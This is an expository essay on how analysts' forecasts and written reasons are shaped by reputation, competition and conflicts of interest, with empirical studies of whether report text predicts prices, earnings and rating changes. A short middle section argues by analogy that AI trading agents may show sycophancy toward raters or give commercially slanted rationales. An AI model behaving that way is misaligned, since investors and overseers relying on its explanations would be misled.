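The mechanism is easiest to see with a single forecaster, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006). Let $\mu$ be what everybody expected beforehand and $s$ the forecaster's private signal. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two:

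$$h(s) = w\,s + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau}{\tau+\nu}$$

Here $\tau$ is the precision of the signal and $\nu$ the precision of the prior expectation, where precision is one divided by the variance, so a vague signal has low precision. Suppose everyone expected the pump maker to earn 2.00 a share, the analyst's signal is 3.00, and the two are equally precise. The honest forecast is 2.50, and readers who trust it will infer the signal of 3.00. But the analyst thinks earnings will probably land near 2.50, which would make a signal of 3.00 look inaccurate. The analyst would rather seem to have had a signal of 2.50, and so publishes 2.25, the honest forecast for that signal. The weight on private evidence has fallen from $w$ to $w^2$.

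Readers who understand this will stop taking forecasts at face value, and then shading no longer works. Even then, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium reveals everything the forecaster knows. Forecasts become vague instead of biased, and in one equilibrium the forecaster reveals only whether the signal was above or below average. A written reason could restore the missing detail, but the forecaster has a motive to keep that detail vague.

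The motive to misreport disappears if evaluators commit in advance to judging forecasts only by the size of the error, or if there is no prior expectation for forecasters to stay close to. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people who wanted to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, although some of their other behaviour departed from the standard theory.

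### Standing out

Reputation can also push the other way. Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2006 paper includes a contest in which very many forecasters compete and the closest one wins. If several are equally close, they share the prize. Moving a little way from the honest forecast barely lowers the chance of being right, but it leaves fewer rivals to share with. Everybody therefore puts too much weight on private evidence:

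$$C = \frac{\sqrt{\tau^2 + 4\nu\tau} - \tau}{2\nu}$$

With equal precisions, $C$ is about 0.62. An analyst with a signal of 3.00 would publish a different number under each of the three kinds of reward.

| What the analyst is rewarded for | Weight on own evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A small error | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Seeming well informed to readers who trust the forecast | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Coming closest among very many rivals | 0.62 | 2.62 |

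Exaggeration hides less information from the reader than vagueness does. A reader who knows the rules of the contest can work out from 2.62 that the signal was 3.00. A rationale that exaggerated in the same way would play up what the writer had found and rivals had missed, which would be useful to a reader who allowed for the exaggeration.

Who exaggerates is less clear. Forecasters who know that they are good have a reason to, because talented people's forecasts stray further from the common view. Economists have usually assumed that weak analysts herd and strong ones stand out, but Aharoni, Einhorn and Zeng (2017) analyse a game between two analysts in which it can be the other way round. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, put both tendencies into one payoff:

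$$u_i = -(k_i-\theta)^2 - \rho\,(k_i-K)^2$$

The analyst's forecast is $k_i$, the truth is $\theta$ and the average forecast is $K$. A positive $\rho$ penalises distance from $K$ and a negative one rewards it. The paper assumes that $\rho$ is positive, and still finds that the same analysts underreact when forecasting earnings and overreact when forecasting capital spending. It attributes this to wishful thinking about the quality of their own information. A bold forecast is therefore weak evidence that an analyst wants to stand out. The theory allows for both herding and its opposite, and only data can show which is more common. One test, *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* (2023), points to herding.

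### When writer and reader want different things

Ben wanted to look clever. Other analysts want readers to buy, for the familiar commercial reasons that Malmendier and Shanthikumar list.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of such a conflict. A sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check it. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

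In a common textbook version, a share's quality is any number from 0 to 100, all equally likely. Investors want to estimate it correctly, and the analyst wants their estimate to be 10 points too high. Investors can't trust exact reports, because an analyst they believed would add 10 to every one. But they can trust a rougher report. Suppose the analyst says only "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). Investors then estimate 15 for a low share and 65 for a high one. An analyst with a share of quality 30 would like them to estimate 40, which is 25 points from either number, so the two labels are equally good. The analyst prefers "low" for shares below 30 and "high" for shares above 30, so seven shares in ten get the favourable label. If the analyst's bias reaches 25 points, no message is informative.

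Writing more wouldn't make the analyst more credible. If the analyst wrote a page that pointed to a quality of exactly 47, investors would have the same reasons to doubt the page as to doubt the number. In the extreme case, which economists call babbling, readers ignore the text, so the writer has no reason to put information in it, and we would expect boilerplate. But full disclosure is possible when the writer and readers share interests, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on cheap talk.

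The possibility that an analyst is dishonest makes honest analysts less credible. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, assume that investors don't know whether an analyst's interests match theirs. Any such doubt rules out full disclosure, and rating categories like those brokers use arise without anyone imposing them. An honest analyst can sometimes convey bad news credibly but never good news, presumably because a biased analyst would report good news too.

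The model fits rationales imperfectly because readers can check some of what analysts write. "Attractive upside" is cheap talk, but readers can eventually check a claim that the order book is full until next autumn. The theory therefore gives them a reason to prefer rationales that make factual claims which could prove false.

### Do the assumptions hold for AI agents?

The economists who built these models had people in mind. What follows is an argument by analogy, not a finding.

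Cascades require private information. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that honest forecasters with the same prior beliefs and the same public information should all publish the same forecast. These conditions are an idealisation for people, but they almost literally describe twenty agents that run on one model and read one news feed. Such agents may agree perfectly without seeing what the others did.

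That is different from herding. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, use the word only for investors who disregard private information to follow the market. They distinguish it from "spurious herding", in which many traders' information happens to coincide, and from the worry that everyone will use the same models, which the research literature calls algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

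Agents from different companies may not be independent either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models had no contact, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but did not separate them. If $n$ forecasts have equally large errors with correlation $r$, their average is about as reliable as

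$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. At 0.77, twenty forecasts are worth about 1.3. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 twenty people would be worth about 4.2.

The comparison may be too favorable to people. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, and part of the 0.77 reflects questions that were hard to predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids that problem by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of questions, they did so 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even across companies.

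Written reasons would help less when agents agree because they share information than when they agree because they imitate one another. Cara's note revealed her contrary evidence, but twenty agents running on one model have none to reveal, and each could honestly publish the same reason. The texts might at least show readers that all twenty relied on the same fact, so that they count it once. To tell imitation from shared information, an operator can rerun the agents with the others' decisions hidden. If they still agree, they weren't copying. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with song recommendations and found strong herding. Hansen and Lee's trading agents, by contrast, followed their own signals more often than human professionals did.

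Reputation is harder to apply to AI agents, and its nearest equivalent is training on people's ratings. Raters who don't yet know how a decision turned out will probably prefer rationales that fit what they already believe, so training will favour conventional reasons. This resembles an analyst shading a report towards the prior expectation. LLMs' known tendency to side with a user's stated opinion, called sycophancy, makes this more plausible.

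The parallel is inexact in two ways. Ben thinks about his audience when he writes, whereas an agent may only be repeating habits from training when nobody is rating it. And Ottaviani and Sørensen's vague equilibrium requires readers who recognize the shading. People who rate thousands of machine-written explanations may not, in which case the simpler result for trusting readers, which predicts biased forecasts, fits better. Developers, unlike labour markets, can fix a scoring rule in advance and reward an agent's forecasts only for accuracy. That would remove the motive to shade the forecast, but it would not by itself make the accompanying text honest, because the text isn't scored.

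The contest theory applies more directly to AI agents. A developer gains many more customers if its trading agent tops a public ranking than if it comes fortieth, so developers have reason to prefer agents that take unusual positions and give unusual reasons for them.

In a cheap-talk model, how informative an agent's rationale is depends on whose interests the agent serves. A broker that earns money from each trade might instruct its agent to make trading sound attractive, and investors would then have reason to distrust the rationale, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. But an agent's claims about itself are easier to check than an analyst's, because anyone with access to the agent can rerun it with some facts of the case changed.

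## Does the text of analysts' reports predict prices and earnings?

In theory, an analyst's text can be anything from full disclosure to meaningless talk, so it takes data to find out how much it tells investors. Researchers have mostly used share prices to test this. If a report contains something that investors care about and didn't know, the price should move when the report comes out. To attribute any of that move to the text, researchers have to show that the price moves in the direction the text suggests even after they account for the rating, the earnings forecast and the target price.

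### The event-study regression

An event study measures how a share price moves in the days around an event, here the publication of a report. Share prices also move with the whole market, so researchers use the abnormal return, which is the share's return minus either the market's return or the return a risk model predicts for the same days. If the pump maker's shares rise 4% in a week when the market rises 1%, the simplest version of the abnormal return is 3%.

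The regression that Asquith and colleagues ran looks like this, with the variables renamed for readability:

$$AR = a_0 + a_1\,\Delta\text{Forecast} + a_2\,\text{Up} + a_3\,\text{Down} + a_4\,\Delta\text{Target} + a_5\,\text{Text} + a_6\,\text{Ties} + e$$

$AR$ is the abnormal return over the five days centred on publication. The other terms are:

- $\Delta\text{Forecast}$ and $\Delta\text{Target}$ are the percentage changes in the earnings forecast and the target price since the analyst's previous report. The regression uses changes because the share price should already reflect the old numbers. The coefficients $a_1$ and $a_4$ give the return that goes with a revision of a given size when everything else in the equation stays the same.
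- $\text{Up}$ equals 1 for an upgrade and $\text{Down}$ equals 1 for a downgrade. Both are 0 for a reiteration, a report that repeats the old rating. So $a_2$ and $a_3$ measure how much further the price moves on a changed rating than on a repeated one.
- $\text{Text}$ is a score for how favourable the written arguments are. If $a_5$ is zero, the score tells investors nothing beyond the numbers.
- $\text{Ties}$ runs from 0 to 2. It counts whether the analyst's employer has underwritten the company's securities and whether it holds the company's shares.
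- $a_0$ is the expected return when all the other terms are zero, and $e$ is whatever the equation fails to explain.

Researchers use the same nested comparison to predict the share price, so they look at both $a_5$ and how much R² rises when they add $\text{Text}$ to the regression.

### Counting arguments by hand

Asquith and colleagues scored the text of each report by adding a point for each of fourteen headings under which the analyst made a favourable remark and subtracting a point for each with an unfavourable remark. They called the total the strength of the arguments, though it measures the balance of favourable and unfavourable remarks. They decided against grading intensity because one analyst's "large" improvement may be another's "very large" one. Upgrades averaged 2.8, reiterations 1.7 and downgrades −0.2, so even a downgrade typically included about as many favourable remarks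 as unfavourable ones.

Each extra point went with an abnormal return 1.04 percentage points higher. The estimate was 4.4 times its standard error (its t-statistic), and about 2 is the usual threshold for taking a result seriously. Suppose an analyst with no ties to the pump maker upgrades it, raises the earnings forecast by 5% and the target price by 10%, and has three more good remarks than bad. With the published coefficients, the expected return is

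$$-2.1 + 0.3 + 2.2 + 2.1 + 3.1 \approx 5.7\%$$

where the terms are the constant, the forecast, the upgrade, the target and the text. The same upgrade with evenly balanced remarks would come out at about 2.5%.

Adding the text score and the ties raised adjusted R², which includes a penalty for each extra variable, from 21.9% to 25.3%. Earlier studies had reported between 1% and almost 8%, but the text accounts for little of the improvement over them, since the regression had already reached 21.9% without it. Revised targets alone explained 18.0% of the variation in returns.

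Returns moved more with unfavourable remarks than with favourable ones. When Asquith and colleagues separated the good points from the bad, a bad point was associated with a return about 2.1 percentage points lower, and a good point with a return only 0.7 points higher. When they tested each kind of remark on its own, an admission that the company had missed expectations was associated with a return 4.6 points lower, while criticism of the management was, oddly, associated with a higher return.

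The paper also claims that text reduces the importance of the analyst's other signals, and in some models eliminates it. Adding the text score to the regression narrowed the gap in expected return between an upgrade and a reiteration only from 2.8 to 2.2 percentage points, so most of the label's effect remained. The expected return on an upgrade fell from 2.7% to 0.1%, but that drop exaggerates the label's loss of importance. The 0.1% figure is for an upgrade with as many bad remarks as good and no change in the target or forecast, and analysts hardly ever write such a report.

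Investors reacted the same way whatever valuation method the analyst described, and the method made no difference to the accuracy of the price target. Share prices reached the target at some point in the following year in 54% of cases overall and in 52% of those where the analyst used discounted cash flow.

The study's weakness is its small sample. Asquith and colleagues coded 1,126 reports, but the full regression used only the 390 for which they could find a previous report by the same analyst that was no more than 60 days old and included a target price. Analysts seldom gave a target price when they repeated a hold recommendation, so hold reports were disproportionately excluded.

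When Asquith and colleagues tested whether text matters equally for all kinds of report, they also removed every report that came out within four days of other company news. That left only 193 reports, which they split into three groups. The figures below are percentage points of abnormal return.

| | Reiteration | Upgrade | Downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more favourable argument, net | +0.8 | −0.9 | +2.6 |
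| Target price 10% higher | +1.2 | −0.3 | +5.1 |

The results for downgrades and reiterations make sense. Investors who see a downgrade want to know how bad things are, and a repeated rating leaves them with little except the target and the text. For upgrades the sign is wrong, since more good arguments went with a *smaller* rise. The paper marks that figure as significant at the 10% level, but only on a one-sided test for the opposite sign. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.13, so chance could easily explain the result. The expected results should be treated with the same caution, because they rest on the same few reports.

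### Tone in 363,952 reports

Reading by hand doesn't scale. Huang, Zang and Zheng (2014), in *Evidence on the Information Content of Text in Analyst Reports*, had a computer classify every sentence in 363,952 reports on large American companies as positive, negative or neutral. They used naive Bayes, a method that learns from sentences that people have already labelled. It counts how often each word turns up in each class, then assigns a new sentence with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ to the class $c$ with the highest value of

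$$P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c)$$

The method is naive because it treats words as independent of one another once the class is known. "Growth" counts equally towards a positive classification in "strong growth" and in "no growth", so the method classifies "no growth" correctly only if "no" counts against positive strongly enough to outweigh "growth".

A report's overall score, its tone, is the number of positive sentences minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total number of sentences. A 40-sentence report with 14 positive and 6 negative sentences has a tone of 0.2.

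After controlling for the three summary measures, a rise of one standard deviation in tone was associated with an extra abnormal return of 0.41% over two days, or about 20 cents on a $50 share. Investors again reacted more strongly to negative text than to positive text. Twedt and Rees (2012), in *Reading between the Lines*, had also found that tone gave investors information beyond forecasts and recommendations. Asquith and colleagues' finding that text moves prices therefore held in a sample hundreds of times larger, though the effect looks modest.

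A price reaction may mean only that investors respond to good writing. Asquith and colleagues describe a 1995 laboratory experiment by Hirst, Koonce and Simko in which people read research reports with strong or weak arguments. When the report was unfavourable, the strength of the arguments changed people's judgment of the share. A regression on returns over a few days can't show whether the arguments justified the reaction.

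Profits are a better check than prices, because investors' enthusiasm has little effect on a company's earnings. Huang and colleagues found that the text also helped predict earnings growth over the following five years, so it contained real information about companies, at least on average. Investors could still have overreacted to particular reports, and later evidence suggests that they do.

### From tone to language models

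Measuring only a report's tone discards nearly all of its content. "Sales missed because a distributor was running down its stock" and "sales missed because customers are leaving" are both negative, but an investor would treat them very differently. Lv kept more of the content by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent text. Lv mainly used Meta's LLaMA-2, with a sample of 122,252 reports from 2000 to 2023 on companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms.

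To avoid fitting noise with 5,120 numbers per report, Lv used ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients $\beta$ to minimise

$$\sum \big(AR - \beta_0 - \beta' x\big)^2 + \theta\,\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers for a report. The first term penalises prediction errors, and the second penalises large coefficients, so the model relies on a feature only if it helps a good deal. Lv refitted the model each year and tested it on 2015 to 2023, with abnormal returns over three days. The score was

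$$R^2_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{\sum (AR - \widehat{AR})^2}{\sum AR^2}$$

where $\widehat{AR}$ is the model's prediction. The benchmark is a lazy forecaster who always predicts an abnormal return of zero. A model that does worse than that gets a negative score, which can't happen to an ordinary R² calculated on the data that a model was fitted to.

Lv also rebuilt the older tone measure and a newer one based on BERT, a language model that takes a word's context into account. Both were trained on the same 10,000 hand-labelled sentences, so any difference between them comes from the method.

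| What the model sees | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Tone alone, naive Bayes | 0.05% |
| Tone alone, BERT | 3.78% |
| Revisions of the three summary measures | 9.01% |
| Revisions and tone, naive Bayes | 9.49% |
| Revisions and tone, BERT | 10.58% |
| Text embeddings alone | 10.19% |
| Revisions and text embeddings | 12.28% |

In a conventional regression on about 100,000 reports, Lv closely reproduced the coefficient of Huang and colleagues, with a t-statistic of nearly 16. Yet the same measure on its own had almost no power to predict returns in new data (top row). In a sample that large, an effect can be certainly real and still far too small to be of much use to someone reading a single report.

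Lv concludes that the text is more informative than the numbers, but the evidence for that is weak. The text scored 10.19% and the numbers 9.01%, a difference with a t-statistic of only 1.66, and the numbers did better in 2016 and 2020. The comparison is also slightly odd, because a report's text normally mentions its own rating and forecasts. When Lv deleted every digit, the text's score rose slightly, to 10.95%, but phrases like "we are cutting our target" remained. The evidence that adding text to the numbers improves prediction is much stronger, with a t-statistic of 3.95, though the yearly gain ranged from 0.3 percentage points in 2015 to 7.2 in 2022.

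Some of that gain might come from errors in the revision data. Lv took the revisions from a commercial database and matched them to reports by analyst, company and date. If the match fails, a report that announces a lower price target will look as if nothing has changed, and the analysis will wrongly attribute the target's news to the text. Missing revisions don't seem to explain the gain, though wrong dates would be harder to rule out. In the 28,837 reports with a complete set of revisions, adding the text's prediction to the revisions' raised R² from 8.9% to 14.7%.

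The text and numbers in analysts' reports contain overlapping information. Lv estimates the profit a trader could make from seeing the reports on one company two days early, after accounting for the effect of the trader's own orders on the price. Over three days, the trader would make $0.34 million using the numbers alone, $0.38 million using the text alone, and $0.47 million using both. The text would therefore add $0.13 million for a trader who already has the numbers.

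### Do analysts merely repeat the news?

Analysts tend to publish soon after company news. In Asquith and colleagues' sample, 53% of reports came out within four days of other company news, most often an earnings announcement. When a price moves around the time of a report, the market might therefore be reacting to the company's news, which the analyst might just be describing.

When they set those reports aside, the text still mattered, but less. An extra favourable argument was associated with 0.67 points of return in the quiet periods and 1.30 points when there was other news. Adding text and ties to the quiet-period regression raised adjusted R² only from 24.8% to 25.9%. Asquith and colleagues conclude that analysts both produce new information and interpret the company's, but the second claim doesn't follow, because we'd see a larger coefficient amid other news whether analysts explained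 that news well or just copied it.

Researchers have had a similar argument about the ratings themselves. Altınkılıç and Hansen (2009), in *On the Information Role of Stock Recommendation Revisions*, looked at prices within the trading day and concluded that revised recommendations mostly follow the news and barely move prices. Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2014), in *Are Analysts' Recommendations Informative?*, replied that the standard database recorded recommendations late, so anyone using its times would start measuring after the price had moved. Using times from newswires, they found large price reactions.

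Dates are also a problem in research on text. Asquith and colleagues found that 41% of their reports carried a different date from the one in their database, usually a later one. A five-day window is sure to include the reaction, but it also includes the effects of whatever else happened that week.

Even after leaving out reports published on the day of an earnings announcement, Lv found that the text predicted returns much better in the first week after the announcement than later. The text explained 9.80% of the variation in returns in that first week. In the next twelve weeks, the figure was never above 2.88%, and it was negative in seven of them, which means that ignoring the text would have given better predictions. A model trained mostly on reports from busy weeks may predict poorly in quiet ones, however. When Lv trained a separate model on reports from outside the first week, it explained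 5.08% of the variation in their returns, which suggests that the later reports did contain information, though less than the earlier ones.

The most direct test compares analysts' reports with the company's own words. Lv used reports from the day after an earnings announcement and transcripts of the earnings calls, in which managers present the results and answer analysts' questions. The transcripts alone explained 4.20% of the variation in returns, the reports alone 9.72%, and the two together 11.96%. Lv concludes that this refutes the idea that analysts merely restate the company's news.

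This is good evidence, but the language model missed part of most calls. It could read only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the median transcript had about 13,000, so Lv cut off the end, where the questions and answers usually are. A typical call lost more than a third of its text.

The other gap is that the measured returns can include price moves from before the report was published. Lv measures returns from the day before publication to the day after, so if a report appears the day after an earnings announcement, the window includes the announcement day. An analyst who writes that the shares fell 8% yesterday on weak orders will seem to have predicted the fall. Lv controls for recent price moves, but only up to two days before publication, which leaves out the announcement day. A separate control for how far earnings beat or missed forecasts covers only part of the news.

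When Lv tested a window that opened on the day of publication, the text still explained about 7%, so analysts' descriptions of the previous day's price can't account for the whole effect. But a report can also come out a few hours after the move it describes, which daily prices won't show. Analysts' text probably adds some information to the news that prompted it, but less than the 9.72% figure suggests.

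### Revised views and repeated views

The figures from Lv are evidence against the earlier suggestion that the text adds a lot of information because most reports repeat the old rating. The table gives out-of-sample R² for reports that revised one of the summary measures and for those that left it unchanged.

| | Revisions only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation revised | 14.99% | 16.80% | 22.63% |
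| Recommendation repeated | 8.71% | 9.85% | 11.76% |
| Target price revised | 16.72% | 17.72% | 20.88% |
| Target price repeated | 1.20% | 2.57% | 3.58% |
| Earnings forecast revised | 10.94% | 14.27% | 16.37% |
| Earnings forecast repeated | 2.89% | −2.71% | −0.66% |

For every measure, the text improves predictions most when the analyst has changed the number. When the analyst leaves the earnings forecast unchanged, adding the text makes the predictions worse.

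This can be reconciled with Asquith and colleagues' finding that text mattered for reiterations, because a report can repeat a buy rating and still cut the target price by a fifth. Lv sorted the reports separately for each measure, so the row for repeated recommendations includes many such cases. The text adds about three points there, in line with Asquith and colleagues' finding. It loses most of its value only when the more sensitive numbers, such as the target price, are also unchanged.

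So investors get the most from an explanation when there is something new to explain. But the figures can't separate the analyst's change of mind from the event behind it. Analysts revise their numbers when there is news, and news moves prices, so there is also more for any text to explain on those days. Recommendation changes are also rare, at 2.3% of Lv's reports, so the 22.63% figure is less certain than the others.

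### Which parts of the text matter

To find out what investors were responding to, Lv sorted nearly seven million sentences into 17 topics, such as valuation, risk factors and competitors, and used Shapley values to estimate how much each topic contributed. Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who worked together.

Suppose a model that reads only the discussion of profits explains 5% of returns, one that reads only the discussion of strategy explains 3%, and one that reads both explains 6%. The topics overlap, so their separate scores come to more than the total. Profits add 5 points if they come first and 3 if they come second, an average of 4. Strategy adds 3 or 1, an average of 2. Those averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to exactly 6. With 17 topics the sum runs over every possible combination:

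$$\varphi_p = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{p\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\Big[R^2(S \cup \{p\}) - R^2(S)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the full set of topics, $S$ is any set of topics that excludes $p$, and the fraction weights each $S$ by the probability that exactly the topics in $S$ come before $p$ in a random ordering.

For this exercise the language model had to process each sentence separately, because otherwise the numbers for one topic would also reflect the text around it. That alone reduced R² by 2.25 percentage points, more than a fifth of what the text had explained. A good part of the information in a report apparently lies in how its sentences relate to one another, and skimming for key phrases or measuring tone will miss it.

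Discussion of the income statement (revenue, costs and profit) received about two-thirds of the credit, although it made up only 17% of the sentences. Within that topic, analysts' interpretation of results received nearly three times as much credit as their reporting of figures, and discussion of past results received three times as much as discussion of expected ones. Several other topics received almost no credit or negative credit.

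Huang and colleagues had found that text was more useful when it gave more space to non-financial topics, which seems to conflict with Lv's ranking. Huang's result is about what makes a whole report more useful, while Lv's is about where the useful sentences are. Still, the tension is a reason not to treat Lv's ranking as a guide to writing a good report. The returns are also largest in the days around earnings announcements, when investors are thinking about profits.

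### Twelve months ahead

If investors absorbed everything in a report within three days, the text would be no help in predicting returns after that. Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, tested this on 1.2 million reports about companies in the S&P 1500, which includes smaller firms. The procedure was:

1. Convert each report into 4,096 numbers with LLaMA-3, a later Meta model.
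2. Fit a ridge regression of the share's return over the next twelve months on those numbers, using only earlier years.
3. At the start of each month, average the predictions from all of the past year's reports on each company.
4. Rank the shares by that average, buy the top tenth and bet against the bottom tenth.

From 2005 to mid-2024, this strategy returned an average of 1.04% a month. Adjusted for six standard risk factors, such as company size and recent price momentum, the return was 0.68% a month (t-statistic 2.64). In a regression on individual reports, the text's prediction stayed significant when Lv added the three revised numbers, but the numbers did not. So over a year, the text seems to contain information that the numbers lack and that investors are slow to use.

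This result is less secure than the one for three-day returns. Lv tried averaging the predictions over 9, 12, 18 and 24 months, and chose 12 months for the main version partly because it had the highest t-statistic. The lowest t-statistic was 1.99. The strategy also lost heavily in the financial crisis and after 2022.

The reports with the highest predicted returns, whose shares the strategy bought, tended to come with downgrades and gloomy text. Those shares also tended to do worse than others on the day the report came out and the day after. The predictions worked better after disappointing earnings. Lv's explanation is that analysts and investors both overreact to bad news, while the analysts' remarks about the long run, later in the report, turn out to be right. For example, one analyst in the sample downgraded a company's shares but still called them "an attractive long-term investment".

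Two studies found that prices respond more to negative text than to positive text, which bears on the earlier concern about persuasion. If part of the fall after a negative report reverses within a year, then investors overreacted, and the size of the price reaction is a poor measure of how much information the text contained.

The analysts who wrote those reports were downgrading the shares. The forecast of a high return came from a regression fitted to past reports and the returns that followed them. A client who reads a single report can't use information that emerges only from comparing hundreds of thousands of old reports with later returns.

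The topics that mattered changed with the horizon. Lv grouped the 17 topics into five and used Shapley values to divide the strategy's Sharpe ratio (its average return relative to its volatility) among them. Strategic outlook, which covers growth plans, valuation and the case for investing, made up 15% of the sentences and accounted for 41% of the ratio. Financial analysis made up 37% of the sentences and accounted for 16%. A strategy that used only the strategic passages returned 1.41% a month, more than the strategy that used the full text. Lv suggests that investors absorb profit figures almost at once but take longer to price in views about strategy. So which part of a rationale is informative depends on what the reader wants to predict and how soon.

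Both of Lv's studies face a more basic objection. The training data of a language model trained in 2023 includes accounts of what happened to large companies in 2015. When the model turns a 2015 report on one of them into numbers, those numbers might contain traces of how the company later fared. A regression could pick up those traces, and the report's text would then seem to predict outcomes that were already in the model's training data.

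If the model were identifying companies and using what its training data said about their later performance, the passages that describe the company and its industry should predict returns best. On their own, those passages produced no significant profit after adjusting for risk factors. Lv's point that language models learn to predict words, not share prices, is a weaker reply, because plenty of the words they learn from are about share prices.

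The most direct check for leakage is to use only reports written after the model's training data ends. Lv did this with four models whose data ended between December 2018 and March 2023, and the strategies did better than before, with average returns of 1.76% to 5.28% a month. Returns of 5% a month are unlikely to last, and the test of the newest model covers little more than a year, so a few lucky shares could explain much of its result. Still, if leakage had produced the earlier returns, returns should have fallen in this test, but they rose.

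For three-day returns, Lv ran a simpler check using only 2023, which came after the training data for the study's models. Text explained 9.30% of the variation in returns, close to the average for all years, and adding it to the revisions raised the share explained from 6.68% to 10.76%. One year isn't much evidence, but the gain from text was at least as large as usual. A useful further test would be to hide the company's name, as Kim and Lim did when they scored reports with an LLM.

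### The reason for the rating

Of the two analysts who gave the same accurate account of the pump maker's order book, only one based the rating on it. No regression of returns or earnings on text can show which one, because their reports would get the same text score and the price should react to both in the same way.

The $\text{Ties}$ variable doesn't solve this problem, because the result shows how investors reacted to downgrades rather than what changed the analyst's mind. Asquith and colleagues found that, in quiet periods, prices fell about 5 percentage points further on a downgrade for each tie between the analyst's employer and the company. Investors presumably reason that things must be bad if even a friendly broker has lost faith.

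The Shapley values don't show what moves an analyst's rating either. Remarks about the income statement account for most of the text's power to explain three-day returns, but an analyst may still have based the rating on a hunch about the chief executive and written up the income statement afterwards. To learn what moves a rating, researchers have to predict the rating itself, for instance by testing whether the text predicts the analyst's own later revisions.

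## Do analysts' stated reasons match what moves their ratings?

If the water utility cancels its contract with the pump maker, the analyst who relied on the contract downgrades the stock, while the one whose bank wants to handle the next share issue finds another reason to keep the "buy" rating. We can therefore distinguish the two analysts by their next ratings, but not by the share price. For a similar reason, Kim and Lim predicted target prices instead of returns. Returns depend on many things besides the analyst's outlook, whereas a revised target more directly reflects the analyst's judgment.

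Predicting analysts' next decisions from what they write can show whether they write what they believe, though it still doesn't isolate what drove those decisions. If they didn't write what they believe, there would be little point in asking whether their stated reasons were the real ones.

### Words that run ahead of the numbers

Ke (2024), in *Analysts’ Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, matched 1.1 million reports from 115 brokers, covering 1998 to 2023, with the earnings forecasts that the same brokers issued within a business day. Ke deleted every number, used a language model to turn the remaining words into a list of 4,096 numbers, and used that list to predict how far the analyst had revised the forecast and how wrong the forecast would be. For the errors, the out-of-sample R² ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on how many years ahead the forecast was.

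An analyst's words can predict the error in the same analyst's forecast. Ke gives the example of analysts who are usually too optimistic when a company launches a product. When they write about a launch, their forecast will tend to be too high. They don't know about the error, but their text reveals the belief that caused it.

Ke also used an LLM to separate the facts in each report from the analyst's opinions, then compared analysts in pairs. Analysts whose reports differed more, in facts or in opinions, tended to make short-term earnings forecasts that were further apart, which would not happen if the reports were pure boilerplate.

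The topics analysts write about also shift in sensible ways. In recessions they write more about companies' finances and the economy, and less about profits and growth. They write more about finances when a company has a lot of debt. Ke reasonably uses the space a topic gets as a measure of the analyst's attention, but an analyst might also write about debt because clients keep asking about it.

Xiao and Zang (2025), in *Vague Knowledge*, compared each analyst's words with what the same analyst did later. Analysts who wrote in a favourable tone tended to forecast earnings too low and raise the forecast afterwards. Kim and Lim note that favourable tone also came before higher target prices, even after Xiao and Zang controlled for the revisions in the current report.

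Their explanation is that analysts often know something they can't put a figure on. An analyst might come back from a trade fair convinced that pump orders are picking up, but not know whether that is worth 5 cents a share or 20. The analyst can mention this in the next report and wait for harder evidence before changing the forecast. A newer paper by the same pair, *Hardening Soft Information*, attributes the delay to the effort of turning words into numbers. According to the summary on Xiao's university web page (HKUST, Hong Kong), the gap between words and numbers widens when reports are vaguer, when the outlook is less certain and when analysts have less spare capacity.

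The gap between analysts' words and their forecasts may also be deliberate. An analyst who wants to please a company's managers might praise the company in the text but keep the forecast low, so that the managers can announce profits above it. Xiao and Zang report that the gap persists where strategic motives are weaker, which suggests that these motives don't fully explain it.

Some of Kim and Lim's ten scores helped predict later changes in the target price. Reports that expected strong earnings growth tended to have a higher target, but the growth score barely predicted whether the next report would raise it again, apparently because the analysts had already factored that view into the target. An expectation that the company would beat other analysts' forecasts did help predict a later raise. Worsening industry conditions and unfavourable upcoming events helped predict a later cut.

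Surprisingly, when the other nine scores were equal, reports that called the shares undervalued were *more* likely to come with a cut in the target and less likely to come with a raise. Kim and Lim suggest that analysts may call a share undervalued to justify keeping the target where it is. Alternatively, a falling price may make a share look cheap to analysts who haven't lowered their opinion as fast as the market has, so "undervalued" would appear most often when things were going badly. Either way, readers who took the word as a sign of growing optimism would often be wrong.

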